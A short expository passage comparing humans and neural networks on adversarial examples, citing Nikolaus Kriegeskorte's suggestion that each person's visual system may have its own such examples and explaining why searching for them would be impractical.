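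Comparisons between people and networks are also uneven, because nobody can compute a person's gradient and researchers can show people only perturbations made for networks. Reznik and colleagues mention the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial examples. To look for them, an experimenter would have to search through pictures using one person's answers, but a person gives only a few thousand answers in many hours, and a picture has up to 150,528 values to adjust.
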